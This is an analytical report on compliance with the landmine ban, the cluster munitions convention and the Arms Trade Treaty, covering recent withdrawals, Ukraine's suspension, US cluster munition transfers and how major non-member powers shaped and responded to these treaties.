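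Most of the fall in the number of states producing landmines, from more than 50, came before the treaty was in force. Landmine Monitor listed 16 producers in its first edition and 12 in 2025. The 2025 list leaves out Ukraine, where companies and individuals appear to be making mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition to the latest casualties. The best-documented recent acquisition is Ukraine's, from the United States in 2024.

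The treaty's members have a stronger record on stockpiles and clearance. Together, 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines. According to Global Rift, the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British-based clearance charity MAG, gives the latest figure as at least 65 states and other areas. But that figure includes suspected as well as confirmed contamination, so part of the increase may come from a difference in counting.

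Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. Civilians made up 84 percent of them. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), in the Norwegian engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad, reports 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 people whose fate is unknown. The total is about 19 people a day, compared with about 25 in 1999. According to Common Dreams, Landmine Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to the end of 2024. The 2025 total was somewhat higher than the average over the treaty's life, which was about 6,400 a year.

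These numbers are a poor measure of the norm because they combine antipersonnel mines with anti-tank mines, unexploded shells and the remains of cluster munitions. They also lag behind the use of mines. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* points out that many victims are hurt long after the fighting, when they go home. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, because people returned after the fall of the Assad government, not because anyone had resumed laying mines on a large scale. In Ukraine, where Russia has used more antipersonnel mines than any army in decades, Landmine Monitor recorded 293 casualties in 2024, less than 5 percent of the world total. Few civilians enter front-line minefields while the front is active, so many of the casualties there will probably come later.

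Casualty counts also depend on access to information. In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. By November the count had risen to 1,891. Even the finished counts for Myanmar are probably too low, as Burma News International's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* notes.

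Counting casualties by type of weapon is more useful. Factory-made antipersonnel mines, the weapon that governments promised to give up, caused 1,540 casualties in 2024. That is about a quarter of the total, three times the number in 2020, and the highest number since 2011. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups that cannot join a treaty, caused 2,077. The rise in casualties from factory-made mines is a bad sign for the norm, although some of those mines may be decades old.

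### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons. On 1 April Finland's prime minister announced that his country would leave too. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its surroundings.

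The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving formal notice. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Lithuania had also just left the ban on cluster munitions. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the treaty at about the same time, and it now has 162 members.

The armed forces concerned had recently advised the opposite. In 2022 the Finnish military did not regard antipersonnel mines as "a critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that his forces had more effective weapons, that mines do little against mechanised infantry, and that guarding a minefield day and night takes many people. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, the Estonian commander Andrus Merilo told a parliamentary committee that "there is currently no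 need for us to withdraw". Mines had not become much more useful in those three months, although Merilo was speaking only of the need at the time, and governments may weigh things that generals do not.

Finland's diplomats changed course almost as quickly. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged every state to join without delay. Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* carries a later statement in which Finland says that it still supports the treaty's humanitarian aims and that Russia's war changed its defence needs.

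Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to produce antipersonnel mines. Overton (2026) reports in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that Finland plans to acquire a million, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the Finnish and Polish plans together in the millions. If they go ahead, the number of producing states will be close to its 1999 level.

At least 22 members criticised the withdrawals, as did the group of African states, the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Austria said it hoped the five would still promise never to use, make or transfer landmines. Ichikawa Tomiko, the Japanese diplomat who presided over the treaty's 2025 meeting, acknowledged that Russia's aggression and widespread use of mines had prompted the five states' security concerns, but called their departure a marked setback.

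At that meeting, in December, the members agreed to express "regret". Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak. The five withdrawals were legal, since the treaty allows members to leave in peacetime. ICBL-CMC called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted".

### Ukraine suspends the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a state to withdraw while it is at war. On 18 July 2025, Ukraine notified the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. According to a bill before its parliament, the suspension would last until the end of the war with Russia.

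The bill relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend or leave some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had accepted the mine ban because Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against it, and that the Russian invasion had removed that basis.

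ICBL-CMC answers that Article 73 of the same convention rules out this argument in wartime. That seems too strong, since Article 73 says only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. Its better reply is that the ban applies in all circumstances and members cannot withdraw during a conflict. The treaty's drafters plainly had war in mind, so the outbreak of a war, however unjust, is not an unforeseen change. The members agreed in December 2025, declaring at a meeting Ukraine did not attend that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

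Some of Ukraine's violations are older than the suspension, or even the war. It should have destroyed its stockpile by June 2010. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) notes that Ukraine is still investigating reports that its forces fired mines into the area around Izium in 2022, when Russia occupied the city. UN News (2025) mentions signs of use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones appear to have dropped. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the other members to press Ukraine for an inquiry into reports of manufacture and use (*Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting*, 2026).

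Until July 2025 Ukraine said that it was complying and looking into the allegations, which meant it accepted that the rule applied. The suspension does more damage than a possible breach, because Ukraine is now claiming that a member under attack has the right to set the ban aside. Most armies that use mines say they are defending themselves, so they could make the same argument.

### How much of this was Russia's doing

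All six governments named Russia as the reason. Ukraine comes closest to arguing that one state outside the ban can undo the restraint of its members by using the weapon. Its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage", since one side may use the weapon and the other may not.

The timing does not fit very well with Russia's use of mines as the reason the five countries left. By December 2024 Russia had been laying mines across Ukraine for almost three years, and neighbouring armies had watched Russian minefields help to stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. Their commanders still saw no need to leave the treaty. By March 2025 a new American president had cast doubt on NATO's guarantee. The five countries' ministers did not give this as a reason, so its influence is a guess.

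The reasons Poland and the Baltic states gave for leaving were about the danger of a Russian attack rather than Russia's use of mines. They would have had much the same case for wanting mines if Russia had invaded Ukraine without laying any.

All the countries that have left the treaty have a land border with Russia. At the start of 2025 eight members had one and more than 150 did not. Of the eight, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended its obligations. Belarus, which is Russia's ally, has stayed, and so has Norway, which criticised the withdrawals. Norway's border is short and Arctic, so it is not a perfect comparison with Finland, but its decision shows that a NATO member next to Russia can choose to stay. Before the withdrawals every EU member and every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty. Now 22 of the EU's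 27 members and 26 of NATO's 32 do.

Myanmar, like Russia, is outside the treaty, and its army has laid mines every year since Landmine Monitor began reporting in 1999. Its neighbours Bangladesh and Thailand are still members, presumably because neither expects Myanmar to invade. Thailand has stayed even though several of its soldiers lost a foot or a leg in 2025 to mines that it accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying. Cambodia denied it. Thailand used the treaty's procedure for demanding an explanation through the UN secretary-general.

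A breach by a state outside the treaty therefore seems insufficient by itself to make members leave. Russia's neighbours probably left because they might have to fight Russia, and its use of mines made it easier to justify taking the weapon back. The five are no longer legally bound by the ban, but they have not so far gone back to laying mines. Landmine Monitor 2026 lists none of them as a user, and Estonia and Latvia have announced no plans to produce mines.

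## What did outside powers do about cluster munitions once the weapon was wanted again?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it against spread-out targets such as infantry and artillery batteries. The bomblets fall on everyone in the area, and some do not explode when they land. These duds can kill people years later, as landmines do.

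Most of the dispute about cluster munitions has been about duds, the bomblets that fail to explode. The United States treated duds as the whole problem and held that better fuzes could solve it, so a government could keep the weapon by promising that very few bomblets would fail. Supporters of a ban replied that even a perfectly reliable cluster munition would hit a wide area, and that tests understate how many bomblets fail in war. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), wind, soft soil and dense vegetation all raise the failure rate. The treaty that bans the weapon does not set an acceptable failure rate.

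### How the United States shaped a treaty it did not negotiate

Norway started the talks, known as the Oslo process, in February 2007, after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations of their own. As with landmines, a group of willing states worked quickly and gave nobody a veto. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. Its members may never use, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapon, and they have eight years to destroy any they hold.

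The United States stayed away from the talks and, according to Landmine Monitor, has never attended a meeting of the treaty's members, even as an observer. Strictly, it doesn't fit the label "engaged non-signatory" well, but it worked hard to influence the text through other governments. WikiLeaks published more than 400 State Department cables on cluster munitions in 2010 and 2011. The Cluster Munition Coalition says the cables show repeated American attempts to influence allies and partners, especially over joint military operations and American stockpiles abroad.

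Joint operations were a real legal problem. Article 1 of the treaty forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it bans. A British or Canadian officer in an American-led headquarters might break that rule by helping plan an attack in which US aircraft dropped cluster bombs. Allied governments therefore had their own reasons to want an exception, and it is hard to say how much American pressure added.

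Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to take part in "military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use the weapon. It also requires members to discourage such use and to encourage non-members to join. A member still may not use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions, but in a coalition someone else often makes that choice.

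Members disagree about how much Article 21 permits. Common Dreams (2009) reported that, on the loosest reading, a member's forces could refuel trucks carrying cluster munitions, identify targets for the munitions and even call in strikes. At least 38 members and signatories say the article does not excuse them from the ban on assistance. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, all close American allies, say it can override the ban. At the treaty's second review conference, in 2020 and 2021, those four and Lithuania used Article 21 to argue against condemning all new use outright.

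American negotiators had done worse in the 1997 landmine talks at Oslo, where they won none of the exceptions they wanted. The landmine treaty has a similar ban on assistance but nothing like Article 21. In the cluster munitions talks, allies who shared the United States' problem helped it more than its own delegation had at Oslo. They did not win everything, and in 2010 the United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain, though the cables suggest it may have kept some in Italy, Japan and Spain, which are also members.

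Washington also backed a weaker agreement in the CCW. The draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that met technical conditions. About fifty states objected, mainly because it would have given legal cover to weapons that the new treaty banned. The talks collapsed in November 2011. This time the CCW's consensus rule let supporters of the ban block an agreement that large military powers wanted. The Cluster Munition Coalition reports no formal proposal to reopen the subject in the CCW.

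### The one percent promise

In July 2008, less than two months after the Dublin conference, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates issued a new policy on cluster munitions, describing them as "legitimate weapons with clear military utility" (Common Dreams, 2010). But he promised that after 2018 US forces would use only those that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. The timing suggests that the treaty had some influence on this promise, which offered other governments a reliability standard instead of a ban.

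In November 2017, the Pentagon dropped its promise to stop using cluster munitions with failure rates above 1 percent, about a year before the limit was due to take full effect. The United States also dropped its geographic limits on landmines. The 2017 cluster munitions directive, issued under President Trump, again allowed commanders to use munitions with higher failure rates. Landmine Monitor noted that President Biden had not reviewed the directive by August 2022.

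It probably still affected what the army bought. A rocket warhead filled with 160,000 tungsten fragments went into production in 2015 to replace rockets that carried bomblets. The fragments contain no explosive, so they leave no duds. The United States last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016.

Eleven members of the treaty have passed laws against investing in companies that make cluster munitions, and banks elsewhere have also excluded these companies. The Cluster Munition Coalition says that questions from financial institutions helped persuade Textron, Singapore Technologies Engineering and Elbit Systems to stop making them. The president of Singapore Technologies Engineering said that investors often asked about the company's position. The three companies are based in the United States, Singapore and Israel,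 none of which belongs to the treaty, so this is some of the better evidence that the norm has influenced outsiders.

The effect did not last in Israel. In September 2025 the US Army ordered a new 155 mm cluster shell, the XM1208, from Tomer, an arms company owned by the Israeli government. The contract allows for up to $829.1 million in orders, of which the army has committed about $210.5 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. Because it is state-owned, Tomer presumably worries less about foreign investors than Elbit did. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports evidence that the United States intends to make cluster munitions itself again.

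The new shell holds nine bomblets, where older ones hold dozens. The treaty exempts some munitions with fewer than ten, but only if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or disable it if it fails. The Coalition says the American replacements may still fall under the ban. When The Intercept (2026) asked about the XM1208's failure rate, an army spokesman replied that the shell had passed all required tests and complied with Pentagon policy.

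### Old shells for Ukraine

By summer 2023 Ukraine was using artillery shells faster than its supporters could make them, and the United States had a large stock of old cluster shells. On 7 July the Biden administration announced it would send some. Biden described this as a temporary measure until more ordinary shells were available. By October 2024 his administration had announced at least seven such transfers, which included ballistic missiles carrying 300 or 950 bomblets each.

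Since the late 2000s Congress has used its spending laws to bar the transfer of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon said that the shells for Ukraine had a failure rate below 2.35 percent, which did not meet that limit. Biden sent them anyway under a provision of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president give military aid despite other restrictions if he decides that American security requires it. The transfers were therefore lawful, but a restriction that the president can waive does little to stop a president who wants to send the weapon.

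The Pentagon's tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check the 2.35 percent figure. Historical data for the same bomblets show failure rates of 6 to 14 percent, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition. One of the two types of shell sent to Ukraine, the M483A1, holds 88 bomblets. The United States has not said how many shells it sent, so the table uses 10,000 as an illustration and shows how many duds to expect at each rate.

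| Failure rate | Duds from one shell | Duds from 10,000 shells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (limit in US law) | 0.9 | 8,800 |
| 2.35% (Pentagon's upper figure) | 2.1 | 20,680 |
| 6% (low historical figure) | 5.3 | 52,800 |
| 14% (high historical figure) | 12.3 | 123,200 |

At the historical rates, each shell leaves between six and fourteen times as many duds as the law allows.

Russia had been using cluster munitions against Ukraine since the invasion began. Ukraine had reason to take care with the shells because it would be firing them mostly on its own territory, and it promised in writing not to use them in urban areas with civilians. Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* reports that American officials said Ukraine had respected the limits. Those limits address the danger during an attack but do little to protect farmers who return to their fields after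 the war.

Leaders of at least 22 countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, expressed concern about the transfers. In July 2025, the US House Armed Services Committee voted 42 to 15 against a bipartisan proposal to stop all transfers of cluster munitions.

Germany was in a particularly awkward position. In July 2024 German journalists revealed that some of the shells had travelled from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany, across German territory to Ukraine. At least 35 members consider such transit illegal under the treaty, according to Responsible Statecraft. Seven, including Britain and Japan, consider it legal. The Coalition does not list Germany in either group, but includes it among the states that say Article 21 doesn't excuse assistance.

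German officials, including the defence minister, said they knew of no such shipments. But a US Army spokesperson said the German armed forces receive documents describing what leaves Miesau, according to the same article as republished by New Kontinent. If so, Germany either overlooked the documents or preferred not to raise the shipments with an ally. Neither would do much to meet the Article 21 requirement to discourage use of the weapon.

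### The record in 2026

The Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, published in September, found that five states, all outside the treaty, had used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since the treaty was adopted in 2008. Someone used cluster munitions in the north of Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but the researchers could not establish who.

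They also could not verify reports that Israel or the United States had used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, one of them told The National (2026). The treaty does not apply to mines, so the Gator bombs that apparently fell near Shiraz would not count. The last known American use of cluster munitions was a cruise missile attack in Yemen in December 2009.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, compared with 314 recorded in 2024. Both annual totals are probably too low, and many attacks in Ukraine in 2024 had no casualty count, so part of the increase may be due to better reporting.

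Outside powers take different public positions on the ban. Since 2015, Russia has voted against the annual General Assembly resolution supporting it, except for two abstentions. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the United States voted against the resolution for the first time in December 2025, when only Russia joined it. China voted in favour in 2024 but is among the nine states where the new Monitor found evidence of recent production. India, also among the nine, abstained in 2024. That June, an Indian company advertised cluster shells at an arms fair in Paris, which French law forbids, and the organisers closed the stand.

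In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send old American-designed cluster munitions to Ukraine. Under the proposed $256 million deal, Türkiye would send 47,000 artillery shells, 2,524 rockets and 70 ballistic missiles, which together contain more than ten million bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) notes that the shells are of a type that left American service in the mid-1990s. The shells alone contain 8.46 million bomblets, which would leave about 508,000 to 1.18 million duds if they failed at the historical rates of 6 to 14 percent.

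One of the State Department's arguments for the missiles was that "Ukraine already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type" (Congressional Record, 2026). Ukraine has them partly because the United States sent some in 2023 and 2024. Biden had presented the first transfer as a stopgap, but three years later the Trump administration cited Ukraine's existing supply as a reason to approve more.

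Congress let its 15-day review period pass without formal objection. Nazli (2026) wrote in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* that Türkiye and Ukraine were still negotiating at the end of August. Nazli also cites a Turkish newspaper's claim that the deal became public by mistake, because exporters usually split sensitive sales into batches too small to report. If so, the public record probably misses some transfers.

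This makes Türkiye's earlier assurances look weak. In 2021 it told the treaty's president that it had not used, produced, imported or transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. The deal could also cause trouble among the treaty's members, because one of the companies involved is Bulgarian. Bulgaria, a member, has said that the treaty forbids both transit and assistance with banned acts.

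### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania was the first country to withdraw from the treaty. It gave notice in September 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, nine months before Lithuania left the landmine ban. It had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions, and in 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty.

In its formal notice, Lithuania listed among its reasons Russia's invasion of Ukraine and wide use of cluster munitions, and the fact that no other state in its region had joined the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had all stayed out, so Lithuania was bound by a rule that neither its likely enemy nor its nearest allies accepted. It said it would seek advanced munitions with self-destruct features, which is close to the American position of 2008. It did not mention the American transfers to Ukraine, though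 they had shown that a leading NATO power thought the weapon useful.

At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's withdrawal or expressed regret, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). That is more than twice as many as expressed concern about the American transfers, even though Lithuania had no cluster munitions and the United States was sending them to a war. The two counts are not quite comparable, because members met a few days after Lithuania's notice and could easily object there. Still, members seem readier to criticise one another than to criticise the United States.

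A working paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), prepared for that September's review conference in Laos, would have members condemn use of the weapon "by any actor and under any circumstances". Britain and others had resisted such wording five years earlier. But few countries are joining the treaty. Ninety-six states ratified it in about its first twelve years, but since 2021 only one more signatory has ratified it and two other states have acceded.

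### Did the treaty make the difference?

All the confirmed users are outside the convention, but we would see the same pattern if countries that expected to need the weapon had simply stayed out. Only 42 of the 112 members are known to have owned cluster munitions, so not using them required little restraint from the rest.

The 42 have together destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Germany alone destroyed almost 63 million bomblets and Britain almost 39 million. Some of this might have happened without the treaty. Five European members had destroyed more than 78 million bomblets before it took effect, though they may have done so because they planned to join.

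Some members have also been tested in war. Iraq, which once produced cluster munitions, joined the treaty shortly before its war with the Islamic State group began. No one has reported that it used them.

There are signs that the norm also influences states outside the treaty. Israel and Cambodia have protested about alleged use of the weapon against them, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), though neither has accepted the ban. Myanmar denies that the weapon it makes is a cluster munition. The Coalition found no reports of use in the recent fighting in Sudan and Yemen, which are also outside the treaty, but it is unclear whether the forces there had usable stocks or any need for them.

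Britain and the United States both used cluster munitions in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Since then Britain, which joined the treaty, has not used them, and the United States is known to have used them once. Judged by use alone, the two have behaved almost identically for more than twenty years.

Britain finished destroying its stockpile in 2013, while the United States said in 2011 that it had more than six million cluster munitions. When Ukraine ran short of shells in 2023, the American government could change its mind and send cluster munitions within weeks, but Britain had none left to send. Britain may have joined the treaty because it was already willing to give up the weapon, so the comparison does not prove that the treaty caused the destruction. But the obligation to destroy stocks made Britain's decision much harder to reverse.

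## What did the Arms Trade Treaty change for the powers that helped to write it and stayed out?

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) sets rules for how a government decides whether weapons may leave the country, and for when it must refuse. It bans no weapon, unlike the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and this makes breaches hard to see. A banned mine in a field is evidence by itself, but a shipment of ordinary artillery shells may be lawful or unlawful depending on what officials knew when they approved it. The ATT is the closest of the three treaties to the commitments on military AI, in which governments also mostly agree to take care with a technology they intend to keep.

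### Prohibitions, risk assessments and reports

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks and warships to rifles. Article 6 bars a member from authorising any transfer that would break a Security Council arms embargo or another agreement it has joined. It also bars a transfer if the member knows at the time that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

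If an export passes Article 6, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess its risks. The exporter must consider whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also consider whether it could reduce these risks, for instance through a joint programme with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, the exporter must refuse the export.

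The treaty does not define "overriding risk", and its members read the phrase differently. According to the declarations in the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status list, Switzerland and Liechtenstein think a state must refuse a sale when harm is more likely than not, while New Zealand thinks it must refuse when the risk is "substantial". If officials put the chance of serious violations at 30 percent, they could approve the sale under the Swiss reading but would probably have to stop it under New Zealand's. Most members have not declared how they read the phrase.

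Members must also report their arms exports and imports every year, but may leave out anything commercially sensitive or related to national security. No international body enforces the treaty. Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014) concluded that the text contains relatively few firm legal obligations, partly because some exporting states wanted to limit their duties to what they were already doing.

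### What the United States asked for

In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against starting work on an arms trade treaty, while 153 states voted in favour. The Obama administration reversed this position in October 2009, when Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, promised active support as long as the conference took its decisions by consensus. The Arms Control Association (2009), a Washington research group, reported that the consensus clause in the draft resolution was widely seen as a concession to American demands. Consensus gives every participant a veto, which is also why large powers like it in the talks on autonomous weapons.

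Clinton publicly argued that consensus would produce high standards by binding every country to them. The U.S. State Department's *Arms Trade Treaty* page gives a more practical reason in its list of American "redlines": consensus would "allow us to protect U.S. equities", meaning American interests. The table compares the main redlines with the final text.

| American condition | Result |
|---|---|
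| No international body to enforce the treaty | Each member enforces its own export laws |
| No required reporting, marking or tracing of ammunition | Members must assess ammunition exports but need not report them |
| No restriction on lawful civilian gun ownership | The treaty regulates international transfers and leaves gun ownership to national law |
| Nothing inconsistent with existing US law | The chief American negotiator saw no conflict |
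| Decisions by consensus | The General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote |

Ammunition was the hardest of these. In his 2012 *Statement at the UN Conference on the Arms Trade Treaty*, Thomas Countryman, who led the American delegation, said that ammunition should stay out of the treaty altogether. He said that states produce and transfer billions of rounds a year, that there is no practical way to mark them so they can be traced, and that every importing state would have to pay for the paperwork. Supporters of including ammunition argued that fighting in a region already full of rifles depends on a steady supply of bullets.

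The American position later softened. Another US official, Ann Ganzer, said Washington had no problem with regulating ammunition but objected to the reporting requirements, according to the Arms Control Association. The compromise closely followed that position. A member must apply Articles 6 and 7 before it exports ammunition, but it need not keep records of those exports, report them, or regulate imports and brokering. Small Arms Survey attributes the compromise to opposition from Russia, the United States and others, so Russia helped to narrow the treaty and later refused to sign it.

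The United States also made sure that the treaty would fit its own export law. It was revising its export controls at the time, and in a 2012 speech published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, it said a central aim was for the treaty to "correspond and be supportive of" that reform. Each government was to keep the final decision on any sale, even if the buyer had a poor human rights record.

In *Advancing the Arms Trade Treaty*, Horner and Kimball asked Countryman in March 2014 what the treaty meant for American practice. He said that it went "halfway" towards American standards and that nothing in it required the United States to change its regulations. Arms companies had worried that the treaty would make exporting harder, but he said they were now satisfied.

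The ATT was therefore shallow for the United States by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, and American diplomats had worked to keep it that way. They got most of what they wanted, unlike at Oslo in 1997, so later American conformity is much weaker evidence of the treaty's influence.

### How consensus failed, and who abstained

The first negotiating conference ran out of time in July 2012. The State Department said it would have preferred a treaty but thought it reasonable to ask for more time, and it supported a second round, again by consensus. Washington had demanded the consensus rule to protect itself, but the rule also allowed three of its adversaries, Iran, North Korea and Syria, to block a text it liked when the second round ended on 28 March 2013.

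The United States then stopped seeking consensus. It was one of 12 original sponsors of a resolution that put the same text to the General Assembly, according to Arms Control Today's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*. On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, though a few delegations later asked to correct their votes. China, India and Russia abstained.

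India's ambassador, Sujata Mehta, called the draft "weak" on terrorism and on armed groups outside government control (Rediff, 2013). India, then the world's largest arms importer, also worried that exporters could use the treaty as an excuse to cut off a buyer mid-contract. Russia likewise complained that the text did not forbid supplying weapons to unauthorised armed groups, but a year later it was arming separatists in eastern Ukraine.

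China said it had no fundamental quarrel with the text, and objected mainly to pushing an arms control treaty through the General Assembly by majority vote. It had already won a change to the text. Early drafts made clear that "transfer" included gifts and loans of weapons, which China in particular resisted, according to Small Arms Survey, and the final text mentions neither. Switzerland, Liechtenstein and New Zealand have declared that they regard gifts and loans as covered anyway, which is probably the better reading, given the treaty's purpose.

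### One signature withdrawn, one accession

The United States signed the treaty on 25 September 2013. Countryman told Horner and Kimball that signing would stop other large exporters from using an American refusal as an excuse and would give the United States a seat at the members' meetings. But ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents saw the treaty as a threat to gun rights. Some senators also feared that later amendments could bind the country without its consent. According to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Prompts Sharp Debate*, supporters replied that the negotiators had already fixed this by making amendments apply only to states that accepted them.

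Congress had meanwhile forbidden the government to spend money on implementing the treaty. Countryman said this would have no effect, because American law already went further than the treaty required. It was a good answer to the treaty's opponents, but it also meant that the United States would lose very little by leaving, since neither joining nor withdrawing required a change in American practice.

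President Trump announced at a National Rifle Association meeting in April 2019 that he would "unsign" the treaty. Trevor Thrall of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the usual objections about gun rights and sovereignty "misguided at best" (Thrall (2019)). On 18 July the United States told the UN secretary-general that it did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations from its signature. In April 2026 the UN still listed the signature, with the letter in a footnote, so President Biden left Trump's decision in place, although he restored the stricter landmine policy.

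Trump's stated reasons were that the treaty failed to address irresponsible arms sales and gave "a platform for those who would seek to constrain" American sales. The second reason is more serious than it sounds, because a treaty that requires little when a state signs it could come to require more as courts, campaigners and other members interpret it. The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, argued that the negotiators had deliberately left the human rights standards undefined and that the standards' meaning would change over time. New Zealand's reading of "overriding risk" shows how that might happen. Supporters of the treaty would call this progress, but an exporter that stays out because it dislikes such changes also gives up its vote on how members apply the rules.

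China, by contrast, acceded on 6 July 2020, a year after the American letter, and extended the treaty to Hong Kong and Macao. Its foreign minister had announced the plan at the General Assembly in September 2019, two months after the United States withdrew and before the pandemic began. The Heritage Foundation's *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty* describes the accession as an attempt to save face at the height of the pandemic, but a chance to look more responsible than Washington is a likelier motive. Joining also required little of China, since the text leaves unclear whether the rules apply to weapons China gives away.

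Russia and India have never signed. The treaty now has 118 parties, most recently Ecuador, which joined in February 2026.

### Did their arms exports change?

American policy documents offer the best evidence that the treaty had any influence, although the chief negotiator denied that it did. In January 2014, less than four months after the United States signed the treaty, President Obama issued a new directive on arms transfers. It barred any transfer if the government had "actual knowledge" that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions or attacks on civilians. This list follows Article 6 of the treaty very closely.

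When Horner and Kimball asked about a connection, Countryman said there was no influence "in either direction". His colleague William Malzahn added that some of the same people had worked on both texts. Countryman had good reason to deny a link, because the treaty's opponents in Congress would have used any admission that it was changing American policy against it. The texts are too similar for this to be an accident, but Washington may have influenced the treaty rather than the other way round.

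The United States also kept the prohibition after renouncing the treaty. Trump's 2018 arms transfer policy put much more weight on sales and jobs but kept the "actual knowledge" rule in nearly the same words. In February 2023 Biden went further and barred transfers if it was "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the weapons for serious violations. The United States, though it had renounced the treaty, thus adopted the threshold that Switzerland and Liechtenstein find in Article 7. In April 2025 Trump ordered a return to the 2018 policy. As with landmines, successive presidents kept the restriction that hardly limited them and reversed the stricter one.

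Even the stricter rule did little to restrict transfers. Global Observatory's *Weapons without Consequences* (2025) cites American exports to Israel as a leading example of transfers that continued despite overwhelming evidence that Israel was using such weapons to kill civilians. In May 2024 the Biden administration told Congress that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law. It held back one shipment of heavy bombs and let most other deliveries proceed. Officials said they could not reach firm conclusions about individual attacks. A test based on what the exporter knows or considers likely depends heavily on the exporter's willingness to investigate.

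The war in Myanmar allows a rough comparison of Russia, China and India. *The Billion Dollar Death Trade* (2023), by Tom Andrews, the UN's independent expert on human rights there, traced military supplies to the junta in the two years after its coup of February 2021. It attributed $406 million of them to suppliers in Russia, $267 million to suppliers in China, including Hong Kong, and $51 million to suppliers in India. The figures include spare parts and raw materials, some of which the treaty does not cover, and part of the Chinese total may come from older contracts. But the coup came seven months after China had joined the treaty, and the army's attacks on civilians were publicly known. Membership did not stop a trade that Article 7 was written to make governments reconsider. It may have reduced that trade, but these figures are not evidence that it did.

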